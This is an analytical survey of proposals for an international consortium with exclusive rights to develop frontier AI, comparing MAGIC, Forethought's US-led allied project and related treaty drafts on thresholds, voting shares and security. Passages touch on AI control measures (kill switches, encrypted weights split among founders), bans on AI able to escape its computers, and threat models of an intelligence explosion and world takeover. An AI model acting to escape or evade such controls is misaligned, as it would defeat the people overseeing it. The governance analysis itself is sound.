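# Proposals for an International Consortium with Exclusive Rights to Develop Frontier AI

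## What an exclusive international AI developer would be

An exclusive consortium is an international body with the sole legal right to develop artificial intelligence (AI) beyond a set limit, while its member states ban such work everywhere else within their jurisdiction. The limit would fall somewhere near frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The work beyond it is called the reserved frontier. Anyone could still develop most AI, including specialised software that reads medical scans or spots fraud. Proponents worry mostly about the possible later development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work people can do, and superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans at nearly all of it. They expect companies and governments competing to build these systems first to neglect safety, and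 they think a developer without rivals could take the time to be careful.

An exclusive international AI developer would have the right to build frontier AI, and everyone else would be banned from building it. The proposal needs both parts. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, point out that safer designs sacrifice some capability and commercial appeal, so open competition favours less safe ones. Without the ban, a careful international laboratory would probably fall behind. The ban alone would be a moratorium, a halt on a class of AI development for a set period or until stated conditions hold, which is a rival proposal with its own advocates.

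More familiar institutions lack either joint development or exclusivity. A joint laboratory, such as the AI Safety Project sketched in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), would pool researchers and computers as the European physics laboratory CERN does, but companies would carry on as before. An inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would check what others build. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a licensing system in which regulators approve large projects in advance. Companies would still do the building.

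### Why the limit is usually an amount of computation

Developers produce a model in a training run, in which computers pass data through a network and gradually adjust its billions of numbers, called weights, to improve its output. The size of a run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs on decimal numbers. (FLOPS usually means operations per second, a measure of speed.) Belfield puts the training run for GPT-2, a 2019 model from the American company OpenAI, at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and the run for the later GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much.

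Developers need so many chips because training takes that many operations. An Nvidia H100, a processor designed for this kind of work, performs at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single one would take more than 600 years to do GPT-4's training. Ten thousand perfectly coordinated H100s would take a little over three weeks, but real clusters lose much of that speed, and runs take months. The chips are specialised because training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do in thousands of small pieces at once. They also require very fast links to each other because each chip repeatedly uses the others' partial results, so developers have mostly packed them into large buildings with large power supplies.

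Training a frontier model takes hardware that a government can find. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the computing power. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but the paper estimates that running a copy of the model takes only a few, and the weights of the largest freely available models fit in about a terabyte of storage. A ban that waits until a dangerous model exists has to police a great many small machines, so most proposals try to stop the training run.

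The proposals set the limit with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty or a ban applies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds thresholds in most of the plans it examined and in the European Union's AI Act, which uses one to identify models subject to extra duties. Under an exclusive consortium, no other developer could train a model above the threshold. Training computation is an imperfect proxy for capability because algorithmic efficiency has improved fast, reducing the computation a given capability requires. Barnett cites estimates of this improvement from 3 to 60 times a year. A fixed threshold therefore allows more capable models each year.

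### Four choices that separate the designs

Designs for a consortium differ on who belongs, what the body may build, who does the work and how complete the exclusivity is.

Membership is difficult to settle because the ban covers only the states that apply it, which favors admitting every country, while each additional country in the laboratory makes leaks more likely. Hausenloy and colleagues would open membership to all nations, with the United States and China as possible champions, and suggest that many states could join the ban while few take part in the most sensitive research. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable" and prefers one between the United States and its democratic allies. Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members: the United States, the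 United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. Other countries, including China, could join later.

The designs share a legal form but differ so much on what the body may build that one might slow AI development and another speed it up. Hausenloy and colleagues want it to start by building provably safe systems that match existing ones, then increase capabilities slowly, and stop if the safety proof fails. Forethought wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, and eventually superintelligence. It argues that a long lead would let the developer slow down at dangerous moments, and accepts that its plan would bring AGI earlier. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply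 than people at any level of expertise. Some designs also limit what the consortium itself can build. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge that reserves training runs in a certain size range for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and bans larger runs for everyone, including the laboratory.

The consortium could employ its own scientists, either at one isolated site or, as Hausenloy and colleagues allow, in a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. Forethought proposes that it instead hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Belfield draws a comparison with the F-35 fighter aircraft, which an American company builds with subcontractors from allied countries, but notes that it is notorious for overruns. Contracting keeps experienced teams together and should meet less resistance from industry, but it also lets the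 chosen companies profit from a law that shuts out their competitors.

The less complete the consortium's monopoly is, the harder it is to distinguish from a licensing system. In the strictest version, only the consortium may carry out training runs above the threshold, whatever their purpose. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that this would also block useful systems, such as AI that improves forecasting or policy analysis. It proposes reserving only runs that are above the threshold and aimed at either AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or AI that can produce potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still do large runs for other purposes, possibly with the project's permission. This would be close to licensing, except that the body issuing the licences would also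 develop AI. Industry would accept the narrower ban more easily, but someone would have to judge what each model is for, and Forethought concedes that outsiders might modify a permitted model into a prohibited one.

A project could also become exclusive without a law making it so. Belfield's allied project would begin as a pilot, with no ban on other developers. If the pilot went well, the remaining private and national projects could merge into it, and chipmakers could sell it their best chips preferentially, or eventually exclusively, for a specified period. If sales became exclusive, other developers could still legally train a frontier model but would lack the chips to do so. Forethought also considers a de facto monopoly sufficient.

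### From Hogarth's island to a proposed institution

The United States proposed reserving a dangerous technology, atomic energy, to an international body in the Baruch Plan of 1946. The recent discussion of doing the same for AI goes back at least to April 2023, when Ian Hogarth, an investor in more than 50 AI start-ups, published the essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* in the *Financial Times*. Hogarth used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own. In the essay's thought experiment, "The Island", experts trying to build such a system would work in a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and a system could leave the island for commercial use only once it was provably safe.

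Hogarth wanted two regimes for AI, both modelled on the regulation of biology. Narrowly useful systems would go through something like drug trials. God-like AI would be treated like gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous, and which governments have at times halted. Hogarth cited CERN as a precedent for the island because it moved potentially dangerous research away from the profit motive and into an intergovernmental organisation. CERN is a precedent for the joint research but not for the ban on research elsewhere. Its machines have few equals because they cost so much, and no treaty forbids a country to build its own collider. The essay had no comparable institution to cite for the ban, and Hogarth expected that governments would probably not act until after a major misuse of AI, "a catastrophe".

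Hogarth's island proposal was a few sentences long and did not say who would run the island or how anyone would recognise an illegal attempt. In July 2023 Ho and colleagues described four kinds of international institution for advanced AI. None had exclusive rights, although they noted that one was related to the atomic authority proposed after the Second World War. In October Hausenloy and colleagues, who cite Hogarth's essay, proposed a treaty organisation with exclusive rights. Their proposal would prohibit training runs above a set number of FLOP, rather than prohibiting development by its aim, and would require cloud-computing companies to block those runs. They did not address whether states would agree to this or what legislation it would take.

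### Who develops frontier AI now

As of December 2026, companies develop frontier AI and no international body does. Most of the leading companies are American. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, values Anthropic and OpenAI at about $1.2 trillion each and puts their commitments to future computing at $895 billion and $750 billion respectively. Google and Meta compete with them. In a ranking for 16 to 22 November, reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 models held the first three places and a Meta model was fourth. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh, and the best Chinese entry, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was 22nd. Users produce the ranking by comparing answers without knowing which model wrote them, so it reflects the users' taste as much as the models' ability.

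A consortium would thus have to take a lawful and very valuable business away from its present owners, or hire them. Much of the technology would also already be in circulation. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, the best open-weight models, which anyone may download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Because a later ban could not recall the downloaded copies, the consortium's exclusive rights would have to start with models more capable than these, and the best closed models are only narrowly ahead.

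### The positions and where they part

There are four competing positions on who, if anyone, should develop frontier AI. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a single global developer with a safety mandate, open to all states. Forethought proposes an allied project in which, according to *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), other countries get real influence over a small number of decisions and the United States runs the rest day to day. The third position is that nobody should build superintelligence for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes this position and would restrict some research as well as large training runs. The fourth position keeps several developers under shared rules. Scholefield and colleagues, for example, would let companies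 train above a threshold, subject to audits and to a network of public institutes that could order a pause. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* would leave the work to one or more corporations with shareholders from many countries, inside a framework that governments define.

The ban can also come before the consortium. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats a global development project as one possible way out of a moratorium, while everyone outside the project remains under the original restrictions.

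Some of the disagreements affect all four positions. Each position needs a definition of the restricted work that officials can apply and update as algorithms improve. Each also needs implementing legislation, which turns a treaty's obligations into national legal duties on people and companies, and regulators able to enforce it. Other disagreements arise only where one developer is exempt from the ban. International organisations are often immune from the authority of national courts and officials, so the founders would have to settle which law applies to the developer and who could stop it. They would also need reasons to think that powerful states will accept such a monopoly, and the record of earlier attempts is relevant to that question. Finally, they would have to say when and how the monopoly ends. This may be the hardest issue to settle late, because a successful project could by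 then be powerful relative to any single signatory.

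## The proposal for one global developer with a safety mandate

The first full proposal for an exclusive consortium is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Hausenloy and colleagues published in October 2023. MAGIC would have a mandate to prioritize safety over speed in building advanced AI. The same small group of people produced several related designs. Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's three proposers, founded ControlAI, which campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI. Miotti helped write two of the related designs before campaigning for an outright ban on superintelligence.

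### Why they would intervene before training

Several plans of that time relied on testing a model after a company had trained it. Evaluators would look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and someone would then decide whether the company could continue. Hausenloy and colleagues think this is too late, because a system may improve rapidly during training and become dangerous before anyone has tested it, and a thief can copy a finished model. They point out that governments control biological weapons without waiting for someone to engineer one.

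*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), a paper for Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, argues that voluntary commitments from companies are not enough. The main commitments on offer were "responsible scaling policies", a company's own rules for testing its models as they grow and adding safeguards. A later version (Miotti, 2025) spells out what such testing would require. Evaluators would need complete lists of dangerous scenarios and of the abilities that lead to them, and an accurate test for each ability. None of these exists, and developers have discovered some abilities only after millions of people had begun using a model. Even if a test did identify a dangerous model, nobody has a reliable way to remove the danger. Miotti also thinks the policies put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because a company carries on until an auditor shows that its model is dangerous, whereas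 the operator of a nuclear plant has to show that the plant is safe.

Scholefield and colleagues, who would keep several developers rather than create a monopoly, also criticized the tests, describing evaluation in early 2025 as an immature science. Small changes to the wording of a question can greatly change a model's score. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, said its evaluations could not certify that a system is safe. Tests can also raise false alarms. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model able to answer hard biology questions may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon.

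All this is a good case for requiring permission before a large training run, but a weaker one for having only one developer, since a licensing authority could also refuse or halt a run. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that intervening during training takes constant oversight and the means to abort at the first signs of danger, which only a centralised facility could provide. They do not explain why inspectors could not do this in a handful of companies' data centres. Their stronger argument for a monopoly is that a developer with rivals will neglect safer but weaker designs. MAGIC's researchers would have the same unreliable tests as everyone else, but they could wait for better ones without losing ground to a competitor.

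### What MAGIC would do

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two compute thresholds. Above the lower one, national authorities would monitor and audit a company's training runs. Above the higher one, governments would prohibit training by anyone except MAGIC. They would set the higher threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of Belfield's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so companies had already passed it by the time of the proposal.

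Hausenloy and colleagues expect enforcement through cloud companies to require no new domestic monitoring, because those companies already track the size of their customers' training runs for business reasons. That may be true of rented computers, but a company that trains models in its own data centres would be reporting on itself. For the longer term, they propose a register of advanced chips and export controls on the chips, their designs and chipmaking equipment. The controls would apply to non-member countries and to members that break the rules. In 2023 the researcher Lennart Heim estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips for a leading model. Hausenloy and colleagues expected that number to grow as chips became cheaper.

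MAGIC would also be one of the most secure sites in the world. Its computers would be disconnected from outside networks, and its scientists would work in separate compartments so that few of them knew the whole project. They would undergo background checks and continuing scrutiny of their private lives. They would sign non-disclosure agreements, which they could be imprisoned for breaking, and agree not to do similar work after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

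The proposal cites the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and stayed hidden from the public, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed its designs to the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most. Secrecy would probably be harder for a consortium with staff from many countries.

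MAGIC's research programme would look for designs with known limits, as an alternative to today's black-box models. Engineers can measure what a current model does, but they understand little of the computation that produces it and cannot say where its abilities end. Hausenloy and colleagues mention "cognitive emulations", systems built to imitate human ways of reasoning in the hope that their limits will be as predictable as a person's. They also mention a design that separates a system's knowledge of the world from the parts that plan and act. They concede that there is little evidence for any of these designs, and that none could compete with a black-box model that had more computing power. They argue that safe designs are possible, since people have human-level intelligence and no single person can wipe out humanity.

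Safety research could be dangerous. Suppose MAGIC found a way to reach a given capability with a much smaller black box. This would improve safety inside the laboratory, since less of the model would be beyond anyone's understanding. But if the method leaked, companies could apply it to their largest models and make them far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose that MAGIC vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. As a result, MAGIC might withhold some of the safety knowledge that other developers need.

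### The order of work

MAGIC's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, the strongest of the day, and rework them until people could understand and limit what the models do. They would raise capability only after proving the result safe. Without that proof, they would wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

MAGIC would release scientific results first. Hausenloy and colleagues want it to build on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, with specialised systems that might help find a cure for cancer. MAGIC would check each result for danger before releasing it. General-purpose systems would follow if the earlier ones proved safe enough, and could take over much of the work people are now paid to do.

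The starting point has moved since 2023, because companies now sell models much more capable than GPT-4. A consortium founded today could either start at the current level and study systems that are more dangerous if they go wrong, or start at the old level and spend years producing safer versions of models the public has stopped using. The proposal includes no rule for choosing, although the choice matters more with each year that governments delay founding the consortium.

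### Who would join, and what they would get

Any country could join MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues hope smaller states would see membership as a way to influence a technology they cannot build themselves and whose harms they may suffer most. Once MAGIC has made a discovery, sharing it with another member costs almost nothing, so every member could have it. Profits from general-purpose systems would be harder to divide. The proposal calls for an equitable distribution but gives no formula, and a large economy that had closed down its own AI industry might disagree with a small one about what is equitable.

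*Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter that calls for a "CERN for AI Safety", proposes giving people access to safe models through an API, an interface that lets outside software use a model without obtaining a copy of it. The letter presents this as a way to weaken the incentive to race. Such access could also benefit members earlier, which might make a long wait for MAGIC's own products easier to bear.

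Member countries would not get access to the research, because open recruitment conflicts with security. MAGIC would select scientists for expertise, check them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and try to represent many countries. Most governments would then enforce a ban at home for the benefit of a laboratory they could not enter. They might accept this in return for safety and a share of the benefits, as the proposal assumes, but they would have to rely on the laboratory's own account of how dangerous its work was.

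### From national bans to a treaty

Hausenloy and colleagues expect the United States and a few other countries with authority over most advanced AI development to each impose a moratorium first. Those moratoria would become the basis of a treaty creating MAGIC. The paper does not examine whether this route is politically feasible, and it presents MAGIC as one possible arrangement that could operate alongside international inspectors or a scientific panel.

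The omission is serious because the first step is the hardest. The United States would have to stop its own leading companies before any rival had promised to do the same. Miotti gives a fuller sequence, in which one major country, perhaps the United States or Britain, would cap training runs by executive order and build the means to halt development in an emergency. It would then draft a treaty and present it at a second summit, six months after the British one. Countries that refused to join would face export controls on chips and possibly sanctions, while those that joined would get technical help from MAGIC. Under this timetable, most of the major AI powers would have signed by November 2024, but none did.

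The proposal's main precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were destroying the ozone layer. Every country eventually ratified it. The treaty shows that governments can agree to give up a profitable technology for safety. But industry had workable substitutes for CFCs, while MAGIC's founders would be asking countries to give up large AI models before anyone had invented a safe replacement. The protocol also left ordinary companies to make the substitutes.

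### How the related designs differ

In *Taking control*, MAGIC would also set the thresholds and update them as algorithms improved. Companies could train models between the lower and upper thresholds if they persuaded a MAGIC-certified regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. MAGIC would also maintain what Miotti calls a "kill switch", a system for detecting an emergency, warning officials and quickly stopping a training run or withdrawing a model from use. Officials would hold regular drills. In one example, they would imagine that users had found a way to make ChatGPT carry out serious cyberattacks, and would arrange with OpenAI to take it offline for a few minutes.

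These powers would give MAGIC a conflict of interest, because it would also be a developer. It would set a limit that applies to everyone else but not to itself, and it would have a reason to set that limit low, because a lower limit would give it a larger monopoly. The United States had a similar problem with its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split the agency in 1974. Miotti would have member states meet at least once a year to discuss changes to the limit, but would leave the decision to MAGIC.

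Tolga Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) would limit the size of training runs at its own Joint AI Safety Laboratory. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the limit is slightly above the size of GPT-4's training run, and the laboratory would study alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. A separate International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission would serve as the treaty's institution.

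*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) also sets two limits, but defines them by risk instead of computation. Only an international joint laboratory could continue development once the risk passed a "tolerable" level, and nobody could continue once it became "unacceptable", until adequate means of control were available. The convention would state broad objectives first and leave the detailed rules to later protocols. This might make it easier to sign, but would also postpone the argument about what counts as tolerable.

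*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 ControlAI plan by Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, would have countries first pass laws to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. These would include bans on AI that improves other AI and on systems able to escape the computers they run on. In a second phase, countries would set up international institutions, including a joint laboratory called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). An International AI Safety Commission would oversee the rules and an International AI Tribunal would settle disputes, so the laboratory would not have to regulate its competitors.

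| Design | Mandate | Exemption from the limit | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, as Hausenloy and colleagues describe it | Build AI that is safe by design and share the benefits | Sole developer above the threshold, with no ceiling of its own | Members verify one another's bans; a monitoring agency follows safety practice, with powers left open |
| MAGIC, as Miotti describes it | Research control of AI, set the thresholds, certify regulators, respond to emergencies | Sole developer above the threshold, with no ceiling of its own | MAGIC's researchers and world leaders decide when to go further |
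| Joint AI Safety Laboratory in the TAISC draft | Develop AI safely and study alignment | Sole developer within a band; the upper limit binds it too | A separate treaty commission |
| GUARD in *A Narrow Path* | Joint research on safe advanced AI, after national bans | May go beyond the limit for licensed companies | A separate commission and tribunal |

### A cautious body with permission to go furthest

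The proposal justifies its ban by saying that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, but an international laboratory would not know either. If training just above the limit is unsafe, MAGIC should not do it, and if it is safe, governments will ask why their own companies may not do it. Miotti and Wasil seem to have left open whether a consortium should be exempt. According to Scholefield and colleagues, they also drafted a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, with a cap a thousand times lower than the one in *Taking control*. That treaty does not mention an exempt consortium.

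Supporters can answer that MAGIC, unlike a company, would have no competitor to beat, so it could work in the order described above and stop when it had to. This is a good answer to the danger that comes from haste. But going slowly reduces the danger that comes from ignorance only where researchers can learn what they need from weaker systems before they build a stronger one.

A better argument for the exemption is that safer designs, as Hausenloy and colleagues concede, may be less efficient than black boxes and so may need larger training runs to reach the same capability. Even a safe equivalent of GPT-4 could then require far more computation than the ban allows. MAGIC would need permission to use more computing power than anyone else, but not to build anything more capable. A compute threshold cannot separate these two permissions. An exemption that lets MAGIC train a large, safe model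 of ordinary capability also lets it train the most powerful black box in the world, and only MAGIC's own mandate would prevent this.

Hausenloy and colleagues use two standards of safety, and how much the mandate would restrain MAGIC depends on which one applies. Early in the proposal, MAGIC must build systems that are "provably safe" and must stop if it cannot. Later, it may move on to powerful general-purpose systems if the earlier ones are "deemed to be sufficiently safe". A literal requirement of proof would probably stop the laboratory at its first stage. Miotti suggests that companies might offer evidence that they understand how a model reaches its conclusions, for example, or that getting round its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000, but he admits that experts do not know how to show that an advanced system is safe. Under the strict standard, the proposal would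 amount to a moratorium, perhaps for decades, during which MAGIC would only do research. The looser standard would let MAGIC build AGI, and the restraint would depend on who judged whether its earlier systems were safe enough.

*Taking control* requires a company in the regulated tier to convince an outside regulator. MAGIC's own researchers and "world leaders" would make the decisions about MAGIC, and the leaders would rely on the researchers for most of their information. MAGIC would employ many of the best people in the field in secret, under agreements that made disclosure punishable by prison and barred them from similar work afterwards, so few qualified people would be left outside to check its claims. Miotti recommends legal protection for whistleblowers as part of a government's monitoring of companies. Such protection would be at least as necessary at MAGIC, but Hausenloy and colleagues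 do not provide for it.

A monopoly would not remove all the pressure to hurry either. Members would join partly for the economic gains from general-purpose AI, but MAGIC would pursue those last. Each year it paused for safety, governments would receive little in return for the industry they had given up. They would also know that better algorithms were bringing the same capabilities within reach of smaller, less visible developers. A director who wanted to wait would have to persuade them that waiting was still safer, and might be unable to show them the evidence because it was too secret.

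The other designs address parts of this problem. An independent commission, as in *A Narrow Path*, would remove the conflict between developing AI and regulating it. A ceiling on computation that binds the laboratory, as in TAISC, would let its members check compliance without judging the science, since inspectors can measure computation more easily than safety. The ceiling might, however, rule out a safe but inefficient system along with the dangerous ones. Someone outside the laboratory would also need the authority to raise it, and enough access to the research to know when to refuse.

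## The proposal for an allied project controlled mainly by the United States

MAGIC would require the United States to close down its frontier AI industry in favour of a laboratory it did not control. William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote Forethought's proposal, assumes that no American government would agree to that. Under his plan, the United States would run the project and its allies would have a say in a few of the most important decisions. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s.

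Member countries would buy shares, which carry votes and a claim on profits, and the project would pay one or more companies to develop AGI. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. MacAskill wrote a draft treaty in plain English. He expects many of the details to be wrong, but thinks a concrete plan is easier to criticise.

Four of the nine founders were chosen because they are essential to chipmaking, but Taiwan, home of the chip manufacturer TSMC, is not a founder. MacAskill leaves it out to make Chinese participation more likely. Taiwan could still buy shares as "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a reduced price in exchange for factories.

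### Why MacAskill wants a monopoly, and a coalition to hold it

MacAskill expects the most dangerous period to begin when AI can do AI research. AI systems would then build better AI systems, and superintelligence might follow AGI very quickly, a possibility known as an intelligence explosion. A developer with no close rival could slow down partway through this process, and MacAskill thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. It could also refuse to build particularly dangerous applications, and would find it easier to protect its model weights from theft.

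In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill explains why a plan with this aim would bring AGI forward. He argues that extra time is worth more once AI systems can do research, because much more labour will then be available for safety work. The systems would not have to be perfectly aligned, because he thinks people could control human-level ones or pay them.

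How long the project could pause without losing its lead depends on how quickly algorithms become more efficient. If the project trains with ten times as much computation as a rival outside the agreement, and efficiency triples each year (the low end of the range Barnett cites), the rival would need about two years to match the project's current model through better algorithms alone. If efficiency improves sixtyfold each year (the high end), the rival would need about seven months. With a threefold advantage in computation, the project would have between three months and a year.

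MacAskill favors a coalition because he fears dictatorship. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), he and Rose Hadshar argue that the first AGI project might become a world government in practice. Its board would decide what the AGI was built to obey. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm other countries before they could respond. They think several democracies are less likely to abuse this power than one, because each would fear the others and insist on checks. They hold these conclusions tentatively, and the danger would be much smaller if progress were slower or rivals could catch up.

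They also defend leaving out most of humanity. They argue that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion is a gain of only one. This comparison counts everyone in the founding countries as represented. If one country holds most of the votes and turns authoritarian, far fewer people might really be represented, which is the situation the coalition is supposed to guard against.

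### Who could outvote whom

The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%, an average of just under 2% each. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, meaning those that neither train frontier models without permission nor attack members. The remaining 23% would go on sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

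Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. These include choosing the company that develops AGI, setting limits on the values it is trained to follow, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty.

If every share carries a vote, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to pass a major decision. The other founders have 15, so all nine founders together have 67%, a third of a point more than they need, and losing one founder of average size would leave them short. The United States could also get the votes from non-founding countries that buy shares. One rich country with 15% would be enough. If such countries bought the whole 23%, they and the United States would have 75% without any other founder's agreement.

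Forethought's summary of the plan includes another rule that would prevent this. Two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) must also agree to any major decision, so any four could block one. The draft treaty omits this rule, and the omission is serious because many of the shares may carry no vote.

Companies and individuals would get profits from their shares but no votes, and some shares would be unsold at any given time. The reserved 10% may not vote either, since the treaty lists influence over decisions among the extra benefits of membership. MacAskill does not specify whether "two thirds" means two thirds of all shares or only of those that vote. If it means those that vote, the allies could lose their say entirely:

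| Shares without a vote | Voting shares left | US share of the vote | Share of the US and other founders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| The 10 reserved | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| The 23 for sale | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Both | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

Before it sold any shares, the project would be in one of the last two rows of the table. The United States could then choose the contractor, deploy a model and rewrite the treaty even if all eight allies objected. It would also have a reason to prefer selling shares to companies, because those sales would not dilute its power. If "two thirds" means two thirds of all shares, opponents holding a little over 10% could block any major decision, because the 23% would not be voting. The founders' rule would protect the allies on either reading, so its absence from the treaty is probably an oversight, but negotiators would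 have to correct it.

The list of major decisions also omits starting or pausing a training run, although the monopoly is mainly meant to make pausing possible. The project's safety policy, which would need two thirds of the votes to pass, might contain rules for pauses. The list includes deployment, but it is unclear whether that covers using a model inside the project to do AI research, which is how an intelligence explosion would begin.

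### Switches and divided weights

These votes would not matter if the United States seized the data centres once the project had built AGI. To guard against this, MacAskill proposes giving the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches for the data centres. He also proposes encrypting the model weights and dividing them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders to act together.

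One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a number in a curve. In the simplest version, the curve is a straight line, and the secret is the height at which it crosses the vertical axis. Two people who each know one point on the line can draw it and find the secret, but one person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. The project would give each founder one point on a curve that takes six points to determine, and the secret would be the key to the encrypted weights.

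This protects weights in storage, but a data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and half the computing power would be in the United States. The kill switches could not disable a copy that someone had already taken elsewhere, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original. If a leader could use the switches alone, any one founder could also shut down the whole project.

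MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. He mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own chips if others break the agreement. The United States would find this easier to accept because it would keep its own chips, but keeping them also makes this version a weaker check. The draft treaty includes neither the switches nor the divided weights, and only specifies where the computing power should be.

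### A monopoly with exceptions

The treaty allows a member to train a model above the threshold, initially 10²⁷ FLOP, if the project approves and the member accepts oversight to check that the model is not gaining a meaningful ability to automate AI research. This is less strict than Forethought's summary, in which members ban all frontier training outside the project.

In the note on differential development, Forethought argues that such a rule is enforceable because only a handful of companies could afford training runs of this size. The project could test a model's abilities periodically during training, or place its own supervisors inside the company. Offenders might go to prison or lose the right to train models. MacAskill compares the offence to financial fraud, which courts punish even though no law defines every form of it. The comparison works for a company that sets out to evade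 the rule, but less well for one that trains a general-purpose model in good faith and finds that it has become good at AI research.

The list of major decisions does not include approving training runs outside the project, so the United States could presumably grant or refuse permission alone. It would then decide whether a Dutch or South Korean company could train a model that might compete with the project's contractor, which would probably be American. Allies that wanted a protected place for their own companies would have to negotiate it before signing.

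### Why governments might sign

The United States would save money, but it might pay more than 52% of the cost, which is its portion of the shares. If countries in good standing receive the reserved 10% for free, the other investors would have to cover the whole cost, and the United States would pay about 58% of it. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue. At that cost, the United States would pay about $580 billion, the other founders $170 billion and buyers of the remaining shares $255 billion.

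An allied project would also bring more secure supplies of chips, and scientists whose countries might otherwise discourage them from helping to make the United States dominant. Some American researchers might be more willing to join an international project than a purely national one, and to accept its security rules.

Allies could apply pressure as well. Forethought suggests that they first form a coalition, then bargain with the United States as a group. They might threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI or build a rival, an "Airbus for AGI". MacAskill admits that such threats are far from what governments would do today, but thinks they would become plausible if leaders believed that AGI was close and could leave them powerless. He also thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as another electricity or internet than to expect an intelligence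 explosion. If they do see it that way, sharing the cost would be a larger part of the project's appeal, and the project would be less likely to happen.

MacAskill and Hadshar's main evidence that the United States might share control is in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In 1964 the United States held 60.1% of Intelsat's votes, but it needed another 12.5 points for fourteen types of important decision. That was 31% of the other members' votes, almost exactly the proportion it would need under the AGI plan if every share voted. For some decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if members still disagreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the European members alone could not block those decisions indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

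The United States had the technology and money to build a satellite network alone, and its allies had put little pressure on it to share. It wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it expected a network run by the telephone company AT&T to neglect those countries. It also needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them to be built on their territory. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969 and kept a near-monopoly for over a decade.

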